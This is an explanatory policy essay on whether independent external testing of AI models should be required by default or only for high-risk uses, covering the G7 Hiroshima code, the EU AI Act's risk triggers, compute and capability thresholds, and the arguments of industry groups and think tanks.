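# Should independent external testing of AI be the default or reserved for high-risk uses?

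## What the G7 code asks for and why its testing clause is disputed

Before a company releases a new AI model, its own staff usually test it. They check, for instance, whether the model would help a user make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, and the company weighs the results when it decides on release. Governments, companies and campaign groups disagree about whether outsiders must also test the model. Some would let the company decide, some would require outside testing only where the risk is high, and some would require it by default.

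Much of the dispute goes back to one clause in the Hiroshima code, the Group of Seven's (G7) code of conduct for AI developers. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its work. Its leaders started talks on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. On 30 October 2023 they published a set of guiding principles and the code, which builds on those principles. In a joint statement, the G7 (2023) called on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to applying the code, and promised to review both texts as the technology changed.

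### The clause

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions, including testing, public reporting, cybersecurity and labelling AI-generated content. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may endorse the code, which its introduction describes as "voluntary guidance".

Under Action 1, developers should take "appropriate measures" to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks at every stage of a system's life, including "diverse internal and independent external testing measures". Red-teaming is the only method the G7 name. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers or malicious users and try to make the system misbehave. Developers should test in secure environments and at several points, above all before they deploy the system or put it on the market. They should also document what they did and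 make their datasets, processes and decisions traceable.

The risks that testers should attend to, "as appropriate", run from the catastrophic to the everyday:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities
- danger to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
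- threats to democratic values, such as disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

Read alone, Action 1 means that every developer of an advanced AI system should have outsiders test it, because it exempts no one from external testing. The drafters could have softened this request, as they did in Action 2, which covers problems found after release and only encourages organisations to "consider" helping third parties to find and report vulnerabilities.

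The clause is disputed because the G7 introduce all 11 actions by calling on organisations to follow them "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". Suppose a developer thinks that its new model poses little risk. On one reading, it must still bring in outside testers, but a small test is enough, such as a week's work by three people instead of two months' work by a large team. On the other, it may skip outside testing altogether, because a measure out of proportion to the risk is not "appropriate". The wording slightly favours the first reading, because "in a manner" describes how to carry out an action, and the "and" between internal and external testing does not let developers pick one. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation, the G7 twice tell organisations in the introduction to take a "risk-based approach", and there is no court or regulator to settle the point.

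The wording is also circular. Developers are to test in proportion to the risks, yet one purpose of the testing is "to identify risks", so a developer has to estimate the risks before it can decide how much to test. It can base that estimate on its own internal tests or on what testers found in its previous model, but the estimate then determines whether anyone else gets to check it.

The G7's members also mean different things by "risk-based". Before the code appeared, the legal scholar Hiroki Habuka warned of this in *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Act, then still a draft, sorted AI systems into four classes, from unacceptable to minimal risk, according to their purpose and who uses them. Under the risk framework of the American standards agency NIST, an organisation instead assesses how severe and how likely each system's harms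 would be. Two developers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one looked up its intended use on the EU's list and the other estimated its risk using NIST's framework.

### From the draft to the final text

The G7 consulted the public on the principles before turning them into a code. The European Commission allowed one week for comments, starting on 13 October 2023, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' response, *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation* (Shrishak, 2023). The consultation covered the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. This draft corresponds to the final *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, while the code adds further detail.

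| | Draft principles | Final principles | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| External testing | "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" | Same words | Same words |
| Proportion to risk | "commensurate to the risks" | Same words | "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks" |
| Systems covered | "advanced AI systems, such as foundation models and generative AI" | "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI | Same as final principles |
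| What testing should help ensure | "robustness, safety and security" | "trustworthiness, safety and security" | Same as final principles |
| Conditions of testing | None | None | Secure environments; several checkpoints, in particular before deployment |

The words on external testing, and those that qualify them, are the same in the published code as in the first public draft, so the ambiguity was already in the draft. Six days before publication, SIIA (2023), an American software trade association, asked the G7 to make clear that external testing was not "the default for all advanced AI systems". The G7 kept the ambiguous wording but narrowed the scope from "advanced" systems to "the most advanced" ones. SIIA had also asked for a narrower scope, though nothing in the texts shows that its request caused the change.

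The clause has not changed since. A timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by CAIDP, a civil society group that wants binding rules, runs to March 2026 and lists a reporting scheme and a growing number of supporting countries, but no revision of the code. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that when the G7's digital ministers returned to the subject on 20 October 2026, they discussed what providers of the most capable models could do before and after release. Cooperation with developers and independent experts would still be voluntary.

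### Which systems count as "advanced"

A developer who accepts the clause may still not know whether it applies, because the G7 offer no test for an "advanced AI system" beyond the phrase "the most advanced". Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call this definition tentative and suggest that the G7 wanted room to adapt. They add that there is no agreement on what to measure. Candidates include the amount of computation, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output a model can handle.

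"Most advanced" is also a relative term. A model that was among the most advanced in October 2023 would not be now, although it can still do the same harm. SIIA proposed borrowing the scope of the White House's voluntary commitments of July 2023, which applied to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". That would apply the duty only to new releases at the top of the field.

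The definition of "advanced AI systems" can settle much of the argument about testing. BSA, another trade association, wanted the term to mean only the most capable models that pose a high risk of harm, according to its *Comments on the Group of Seven Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles* (2023). If the G7 adopted that definition, a rule requiring external testing of all advanced systems would cover nearly the same models as a rule requiring it only for high-risk ones. Under a broad definition, the first rule would cover many more models than the second.

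### Who tests, and what

Internal testing is done by the developer's own staff. BSA stresses that they can work in a team independent of the one that built the model. Such a team is still not independent of the company. External testing is done by a person or body outside the developer. The G7's phrase "independent external" adds a second condition, that the tester be free of the developer's control. A contractor who works outside the company but lets it decide what the report may contain is external but not independent.

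The G7 clause concerns testing, which differs from auditing. A tester gives a model tasks, or attacks it, and observes what it does. An auditor systematically checks evidence to see whether a company's claims are true or its practices meet a standard. That may involve testing the model, or only reading documents and interviewing staff. Verification is narrower and means confirming one particular claim, for example that the model a company released is the same one it tested. Testing may uncover a dangerous capability that an audit of the company's procedures could miss, but it may not show whether the company keeps its promises.

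The third distinction is between a model, a system and a use. A model is the trained software. A system is a product built around it, with an interface, filters and perhaps access to other tools. A use is what somebody does with the product. The same model can be part of a homework helper and a bank's lending software. Some of the risks on the G7's list, such as knowledge of how to make weapons, are already present in the model, while others, such as discrimination against loan applicants, appear only when somebody uses a system. The G7 code does not separate these levels, and its term "advanced AI systems" includes foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products.

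Different organisations are often responsible at each level. A developer designs or produces an AI system, and a deployer uses it. BSA's examples are a software company that develops speech recognition and a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The software company generally cannot see how customers use its product, and the bank knows little about how its AI system was developed. Under the code's revised reporting scheme, which the OECD (2026) launched in May, organisations report as model developers, application developers or deployers. A duty to arrange outside testing could fall on any of the three.

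### Four positions

With these terms in place, the main answers to the question are short:

- External testing is always optional: the developer decides whether outsiders add anything, which is in substance BSA's view, since it asked the G7 to delete the reference to them.
- External testing is required only for high-risk uses, which is close to SIIA's view, although SIIA went no further than saying that it "may be appropriate" there.
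- External testing is required by default, with exemptions: the developer must arrange it unless it can show that a listed exception applies.
- External testing is required of everyone within the rule's scope, whatever the risk.

The two middle positions both require outside tests for risky models and not for harmless ones, but they differ on models whose risk is not yet known. Under a rule for high-risk uses only, such a model goes without an outside test until somebody shows that it belongs in the high-risk class, while under a default with exemptions it is tested unless the developer shows that it need not be. The risk of a new general-purpose model is normally uncertain, because people will use it in ways its developer has not thought of.

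A proposal on labelling shows how a default with exemptions might be worded. The draft G7 principles encouraged developers to label AI systems "where possible and appropriate". In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Davies proposed making labels "standard and default" instead and spelling out any exceptions, such as certain uses in policing or national security. The same edit to Action 1 would remove most of its ambiguity. It would also require the G7 to agree on a list of exceptions, which it has not had to do so far.

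### What "required" means in a voluntary code

When a law requires an outside test, a regulator can fine a developer who skips it or hold up the release. The Hiroshima code has no such penalties. Shrishak objected in 2023 that people harmed by an AI system could not use the code to complain to a regulator or go to court. Because the code is voluntary, developers have to meet its requirements only if they want to claim truthfully that they follow it, and those who dislike a requirement can decline to sign. Even a test required of everyone would therefore apply only to developers who volunteered, and a very strict clause may reach fewer of them than a milder one.

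The wording still matters. Habuka and Socol de la Osa list several ways a text like this can gain force. Companies may write it into contracts, courts may consider it when deciding whether a company was negligent, and legislators may copy it. A vague clause is little help for any of these purposes, because a judge or contracting party needs to know what the developer should have done.

Newer promises have the same weakness. On 9 November 2026, the leaders of six countries and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They committed to strict compliance with safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Canada and France were the only G7 members among the first signatories. The French safety group CeSIA complained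 that the call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

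## What counts as high risk: the use, the model or the developer

A rule that requires outside testing for only some AI systems must define what triggers the requirement. Lawmakers have tried three triggers: the system's use, such as screening job applicants; the model's training compute or capabilities; and the developer's revenue or spending. Regulators need different facts to apply each one, and a product that is high-risk by one measure may be out of scope by another.

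### The use

The EU's AI Act is the best-known law that classifies AI as high-risk by its use. A system can qualify in two ways. First, its provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, may intend it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Second, the system may be a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an outside check under EU product law.

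To apply the list, a regulator has to know a system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An official can therefore classify a system from these documents before anyone has run it. But the provider writes them, so it has a good deal of control over the result. A tool for ranking job applicants is on the list, but a tool for summarising documents is not, even if some recruiters buy it to summarise CVs. A provider may also conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the use is listed. It then has to document that assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody outside has to approve it first.

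Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system's use determines who carries out the assessment.

In seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, the provider assesses its own system's compliance. A company whose software rejects job applicants, for example, assesses its own product. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision with a summary, describes this route as "internal control", which does not involve a notified body (an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party assessments). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal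 requirements, and confirms that it designed and developed the system as documented.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes identifying people by their faces at a distance and inferring their emotions. The assessment route depends on harmonised standards, the official European technical standards for complying with a law. A provider that has applied them in full may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if it has applied them only in part, or if there are no such standards and no official substitute. If the system is meant for the police, for immigration or asylum authorities or for an EU institution, a public regulator replaces the notified body.

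A biometric system must have an outside check if the standards are incomplete or the provider hasn't fully followed them. Two companies could sell equally intrusive face-recognition systems, and only the one that departed from the standard would need the check. Compulsory outside checks should become rarer once the standards are complete.

Providers of AI in regulated products follow the procedure in the product's own legislation and add the AI Act's requirements to it. If medical device law requires a notified body to assess a device, that body also assesses the AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the rules in July 2026 to limit this route. Manufacturers do not have to choose third-party assessment only because their product contains high-risk AI. If product law lets them assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so,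 provided they also apply standards covering the AI requirements. Under the amendments, software that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moves to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent rules by August 2028.

Even a notified body may not do much testing. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the quality system. The Act's definition of an assessment body includes testing, but the procedure starts from the provider's own documents and is closer to an audit than to red-teaming.

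"High-risk" in the AI Act therefore usually means that the provider has more to document and check, and seldom that an outsider has tested the system. The Commission can change this without a new law by extending the notified-body route to the other seven areas. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

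A law that defines high risk by use can still require independent testing, though the EU mostly chose self-assessment. Vietnam's AI law also sorts systems by risk, and according to the law firm Cooley, it requires independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes.

### The model

Most model-based triggers rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once that total passes 10²⁵. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which asks for external evaluation with some exemptions, applies only to models in this class (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Illinois sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

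The regulator needs only one number from the developer, the total number of operations used. PPC Land, a trade news site, describes two ways to estimate it, by tracking chip use or by calculating it from the model's architecture. For example, 10,000 chips that each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second pass 10²⁵ after about 29 days. The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold.

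Compute is a practical measure because a developer knows the figure early. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that this can happen before training is complete. A regulator could use that time to arrange a test before release.

The Commission can also make exceptions to the threshold in both directions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model passed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The extra duties are therefore the default for large models unless the provider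 can justify an exemption, while for smaller models the burden of proof lies with the Commission.

Compute thresholds depend on figures that are hard to verify, and they date quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them or of discovering undeclared training runs. It also estimates that training compute for leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the leaders unless somebody raises it.

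Training is also only part of what makes a model capable. A developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it use more computation to answer, called inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing thresholds and finds that none of them counts inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would be a better guide to capability but harder to apply, because inference compute varies with the product and even with the question. The same paper notes that a small model can keep much of a larger one's performance by learning from it, a process called distillation. A threshold for training compute may therefore cover the large model but miss the small one.

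The alternative is to define the class by capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose model or system as "frontier" if it is no more than twelve months behind the best across a wide range of benchmarks. They prefer this because capabilities are more directly related to risk than computing power or money. To apply this definition, a regulator would need an agreed set of benchmarks, the new model's scores, and a record of the best scores a year earlier. Before release, only the developer can produce the new model's scores unless it lets somebody else run the model. A developer also may not know how capable a model is until it has trained it, whereas it can plan its compute in advance.

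This definition moves with the field, which solves the problem of the ageing threshold, but the number of systems in scope then depends on the pace of progress. If progress slows, the best scores of a year ago will be close to today's and very few systems will be in scope, while faster progress will bring in many. As with the G7's phrase "the most advanced", a model also drops out of scope when the leading models get far enough ahead of it. And because the benchmarks measure general ability, a specialised model that is good at biology and bad at everything else could fall outside the definition. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk.

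### The developer

A revenue threshold is the easiest to apply, because the figure is in the company's accounts. From 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Cooley. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, which doesn't necessarily involve testing the model.

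The case for such a threshold is largely that some companies can't bear the burden of an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups unable to undergo even a light audit might give up on launching a product. They also note that proxies like revenue, spending and compute are more predictable for companies than a measure of capability, which helps explain why lawmakers use them more.

Revenue has little to do with danger, though. A company may spend billions on a model before it has sold anything. A spending threshold would cover that company, but the regulator would have to decide whether to count rented computers, chips bought for several purposes, and the salaries of researchers who also work on other things. Neither threshold would cover a small company that built an unusually capable model on a modest budget.

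### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases illustrate how the triggers apply. A software company with 40 employees sells a tool that ranks job applicants, built on a small language model. A large company offers a general chatbot that runs on a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The same company uses its next, even larger model for AI research but does not release it. A company with 30 employees releases a general-purpose model that performs as well as the best models of eight months ago, though it was trained with only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, partly on a bigger model's answers.

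| | Use (EU high-risk list) | Compute (EU, 10²⁵) | Capability (within a year of the best) | Developer (Illinois, $500 million and 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool on a small model | Covered, but the provider assesses itself | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| General chatbot on a frontier model | Not covered unless its purpose becomes a listed one | Covered | Covered | Covered |
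| Frontier model used only inside its developer | Doubtful | Over the threshold, but the law's reach is disputed | Covered, if outsiders can learn its scores | Covered |
| Capable model from a small firm | Not covered unless intended for a listed use | Not covered unless the Commission designates it | Covered | Not covered |
| What the trigger misses | Dangerous abilities of models with no listed purpose | Efficient models, and harmful uses of small ones | Specialised models, and harmful uses of weak ones | Small developers, whatever they build |

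The hiring tool is the only one of the four that is plainly high-risk by use, and the only one that no other trigger covers. Yet it could do real harm, for instance by rejecting qualified women at every company that buys it. If a very large company sold the same tool, a threshold based on revenue alone would cover it, but it would also cover everything else the company makes. The Illinois law avoids this by also requiring a frontier model.

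The chatbot, by contrast, has no listed purpose because its maker doesn't advertise it for any particular use. The use-based trigger therefore doesn't cover it, even though it is one of the most capable products on the market.

The third case, a model used internally before release, is the hardest legally. Such use is common, and OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats whether the Act covers such models as an open question. The Act covers providers who put a system into service, including "for own use", which suggests that it does. But it excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development work before a product reaches the market. The European Commission considers an unreleased model to be on the market if the developer uses it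 for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps to design its successor may meet neither condition.

American state law is clearer here. Pistillo cites California's SB 53, under which large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. In Illinois, such developers must also send the state summaries of those assessments, normally every three months. The yearly audit covers compliance with these duties. But a developer that sells nothing and uses its model only internally would not meet the revenue threshold, however much it had spent.

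The small firm's model is below both compute thresholds, and the firm is below the revenue threshold. Only the capability definition covers the model automatically, and only if somebody runs the benchmarks. In the EU, the Commission can partly close this gap by designating smaller models, but it has to notice them first. The gap is wider if the firm starts from somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Most fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of data) uses less than that.

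How lawmakers combine the triggers matters as much as which ones they choose. Illinois requires an audit only if a developer meets both the compute and revenue thresholds. Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, any one of which would be enough. If meeting the threshold in any one column of the table were enough, all four products would be covered, though the small firm's model would be covered only if somebody ran the benchmarks. More harmless systems would also be covered, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically expert regulators could quickly exempt them.

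### When nobody knows the uses yet

The use-based trigger works best when a product has one purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose when its developer releases it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned from a group of academics, notes that such models can in theory be used in almost every domain. In practice, people use them unevenly. Anthropic's figures for its Claude models, for example, showed that use was concentrated in software development and technical writing. But a developer learns how people use its model only after release, and the public may never learn it. In a 2024 index of developer transparency, developers scored lowest on information about downstream impact, averaging 15%.

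If the law requires testing only once a listed use appears, the model will already be in many products by then, which is too late for some risks. A model that can help someone break into a power company's network has that ability from the day of release, whatever its developer intended, and an attacker will not register a high-risk use. If the developer has also published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back. For risks of this kind, the requirement to test has to depend on a property of the model.

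Defenders of use-based rules reply, with good reason, that testing a model reveals little about a particular deployment. Whether the hiring tool discriminates depends on how its maker instructs the model, which records it feeds in, where it sets the cut-off score and whether a recruiter reads the rejected applications. A test of the model alone covers none of these. A model could pass a demanding outside evaluation of weapons knowledge and cyber skills, and a customer could still build an unfair hiring tool on it.

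Brundage and colleagues accept this, although they argue for audits of frontier developers. They write that improving a model benefits everything built on it, and that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. But they also call for separate assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings. The objection is therefore a reason not to replace deployment tests with model tests, but it does not weaken the case for testing models. The G7's list of risks includes both weapons and discrimination, so neither a model trigger nor a use trigger would cover the whole list on its own.

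A two-level arrangement works only if the companies cooperate. Suppose a customer turns the general chatbot into a hiring tool and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the chatbot's maker must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access, including for testing. But the maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A customer who does so anyway has to assess the tool without the maker's help.

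## The case for proportionate testing and the case for a default

Both sides agree that a spelling checker doesn't need outside red-teaming and that a dangerous model shouldn't be released untested. They disagree about how much an external test adds to a good internal one, and about what should happen while a model's risk is still uncertain.

### The case for proportion

BSA sent its comments to the G7 on 9 November 2023, ten days after the code came out. Its members then included IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce. Its argument on testing runs as follows:

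1. Testing is a key part of identifying risks.
2. Internal testing can identify and mitigate risks, and a team independent of the developers can carry it out.
3. External testing raises concerns about trade secrets and other proprietary information that internal testing does not.
4. The G7 should therefore promote internal testing, remove the reference to external testing, and leave organisations to choose it when they see fit.

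The premises are plausible, but the conclusion also requires that internal testers find nearly everything outsiders would, and BSA claims only that they "can" find risks. The argument applies equally to dangerous and harmless models, since both contain trade secrets, so it is an argument against requiring external testing at all. The level of risk matters only in BSA's separate request to limit the term "advanced AI systems" to high-risk models.

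BSA's *Enhancing AI Accountability* (2024) gives a fuller case, this time against mandatory third-party audits. It argues that there are no comprehensive standards for AI audits, and no body that oversees AI auditors as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees financial auditors in the United States. BSA's Aaron Cooper also raised the lack of standards: "In order to audit something, you need to have a standard" (quoted in Ng, 2024, *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*). *Enhancing AI Accountability* also argues that an auditor may need personal data that the company has promised to protect, and that small firms can assess their own systems with existing staff but may struggle to pay an outsider. It adds that a regulator that suspects a problem can already ask to see a company's impact assessment, an internal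 document that sets out a system's risks and what the company has done about them.

An audit depends on standards more than a test does. If a tester gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester has found a fault whether or not a standard exists. Standards matter more when the tester finds nothing, because without them nobody can tell whether the model is safe or the test was weak.

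The comparison with finance also supports BSA less than it seems to. American law has required listed companies to have independent audits since the 1930s, but Congress created the PCAOB only in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The requirement came about seventy years before the kind of oversight BSA wants first. But Enron had an outside auditor, so a requirement without good oversight can fail badly.

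### Microsoft's three conditions

While experts were drafting the EU code, a more detailed version of the case appeared in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a five-page paper with no named author. Microsoft Deutschland sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the company's entry in Germany's official lobbying register (Lobbyregister), *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

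Microsoft's paper starts from the law. The AI Act obliges providers to evaluate their models but does not say how, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes before the articles) allows internal or external testing. The paper then turns to practice. The science of evaluation is young, few outsiders can assess systemic risks, and there are no settled criteria for telling whether an external test is valid. A requirement would therefore use up limited resources for risk management without clear benefit. Microsoft concludes that external assessment should be optional, and that the code should encourage it before release only when three conditions are met:

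- the model poses additional risks compared with existing models in the systemic-risk class
- the provider lacks the internal expertise to assess those risks
- the provider can find qualified external assessors

The legal premise matters for the EU code, whose purpose is to show compliance with the Act. Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on a technology policy blog, adds that legislators explicitly rejected mandatory external assessments when they negotiated the Act. But the legal argument has no bearing on whether outside tests are useful, and the G7's Hiroshima code does not have to stay within European law.

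The argument that the science of testing is young is weaker than it looks, because internal testers rely on the same science. If nobody can yet say whether a test is valid, a developer's own results are uncertain too, and a second set of results from people using other methods becomes more valuable. Microsoft's point about the shortage of assessors is stronger, and a later section examines it.

In February 2025, Google's German subsidiary had filed a text similar to Microsoft's, according to the register entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). That text, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, presents the views of several unnamed model providers, who also wanted external assessment to be optional. They wanted the code to encourage it only if a provider lacks relevant expertise or information and also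 cannot show that its model poses no "substantial" additional risk.

The companies also objected to the access the draft would have given outsiders. White-box access lets a tester see inside a model, including its weights, and grey-box access lets a tester see part of this. The companies called both a "red line" because of the danger to security and intellectual property. They said outsiders should work only through an API, the connection customers' software uses to send requests to a model, and should publish their results only with the provider's consent.

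### Requiring outside tests only where the risk is high

Other advocates of proportionate testing would make outside checks compulsory for high-risk AI. The American consumer group Consumer Reports (2023) told the US government that developers and deployers of high-risk AI should have to submit their products to "rigorous, independent third-party testing". The *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, called for independent testing centres to assess AI, beginning with high-risk uses in sectors such as healthcare, transport and energy. NTIA (2024), the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, recommended that federal agencies require independent audits of high-risk models and systems, in some cases both before release and on a continuing basis.

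NTIA also conceded that internal evaluations were "more mature and robust currently than independent evaluations", and BSA quotes this line to argue for waiting. But NTIA proposed that the government require independent evaluations for high-risk AI, fund independent evaluators, develop audit standards and certify auditors. The two organisations disagreed about whether a market for independent evaluations would grow before anyone was required to buy them.

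Trade associations have opposed even this narrower requirement. In 2025 California legislators considered AB 1018, a bill on software that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a home. It would have required developers to hire third-party auditors. BSA (2025) agreed that companies should have duties when they use AI for such decisions, but wanted risk management programmes and impact assessments instead of outside audits. A coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), called the bill's auditor requirements "unworkable, unnecessary, and unjustified".

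"Proportionate testing" can mean two different things. Consumer Reports and NTIA would require outside checks once the risk is high enough. BSA would have companies do more internal work as the risk rises, but would not require outside checks at any level of risk. The G7's phrase "commensurate to the risks" is consistent with both positions.

### The case for a default

The think tank interface published the most direct argument for a default on 20 March 2025, during the last round of drafting on the EU code. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argue in these steps:

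1. Developers profit from releasing models, and testers have wide discretion over their methods, so internal tests can be biased.
2. EU law requires independent checks in other industries when risks are high, complex or uncertain.
3. Small companies that build on general-purpose models need independent information about them and cannot make the developer supply it.
4. Tests cost little compared with the millions or billions that large developers spend on training.
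5. The EU code should therefore require third-party assessment before deployment, unless a provider searches for four weeks and finds no qualified assessor.

Soder and Oueslati compare the conflict of interest in internal testing to writing and grading one's own exam. A tester who works for the developer decides what to ask the model, how hard to push it and when to stop. Each choice can be defensible and still make a favorable result more likely. A separate internal team would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

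Their examples are Enron, the German payments company Wirecard, and Boeing. Enron and Wirecard are awkward choices, because outside auditors approved both companies' accounts for years. The two cases are equally good evidence that profit can corrupt a company's account of itself and that an outsider whom the company picks and pays may not correct it. BSA raises much the same objection to AI audits, complaining that companies can choose auditors by their own preferred criteria. To address this, Soder and Oueslati propose that the EU's AI Office accredit assessors and check their independence.

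EU law lets many manufacturers and most providers of high-risk AI assess their own products, so the comparison with other industries is also weaker than they suggest when they ask why general-purpose models should be treated differently "if syringes and boilers are subject to third-party assessment". Their better example is the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Legislators imposed that duty even though few firms had experience of such audits and the platforms' data was sensitive, which are two of the objections that companies now raise about AI. But the duty covers only platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU, so it is a default only for a small class of companies above a threshold.

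#### One test for many users

The most distinctive part of the case concerns small companies. A carmaker is usually powerful enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large developer's model gets terms that Soder and Oueslati describe as "take it or leave it". The start-up bears part of the legal and reputational risk if the model goes wrong, yet cannot properly inspect it.

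Suppose 1,000 companies build on one model, and each would have to spend $20,000 to check it for the same weaknesses. Together they would spend $20 million, largely on repeating one another's work. A single outside test that covered the same weaknesses for $1 million would save $19 million. These figures are invented, but the saving does not depend on their exact size. The developer can also repair the model, whereas a customer who finds a weakness can only work around it or switch to another supplier. NTIA's *Requisites for AI Accountability* (2024) records similar reasoning from its public consultation, in which commenters gave good reasons to hold developers accountable for the critical decisions they make upstream.

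A shared test spares customers only the checks they have in common. It could show that a model is easy to trick into ignoring its instructions, which affects everybody who builds on it, but each company would still have to test its own product for faults such as discrimination.

BSA and interface both claim to speak for small firms, but BSA is concerned with those that would have to pay for an audit, and interface mainly with those that would benefit from audits of other companies. Both can be right if the testing requirement applies to large developers and exempts small firms that build on their models. A small firm that trains a powerful model itself is a harder case. Soder and Oueslati expect a requirement to help such firms in the long run, because more assessors would enter the market and prices would fall. Unless and until that happened, the firms would have to pay today's prices.

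### A rule for when outside testing pays

Most of these arguments are claims about costs and benefits, and a simple rule shows how they fit together. External testing is worth it when

p × a × H > C + D

Here p is the chance that outsiders find a serious fault that the developer missed, and a is the chance that somebody then acts on the finding. H is the harm that acting on it avoids, C is the cost of the test, and D is the cost of any delay to the release.

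The table applies the rule to a tool that summarises meeting notes and to a powerful new general-purpose model. All the numbers are invented, but a later section gives measured costs.

| | Meeting-notes tool | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a serious fault that the developer missed (p) | 2% | 5% |
| Chance that somebody acts on it (a) | 80% | 60% |
| Harm avoided (H) | $500,000 | $500 million |
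| Expected benefit (p × a × H) | $8,000 | $15 million |
| Cost of the test (C) | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Cost of delay (D) | $20,000 | $4 million |
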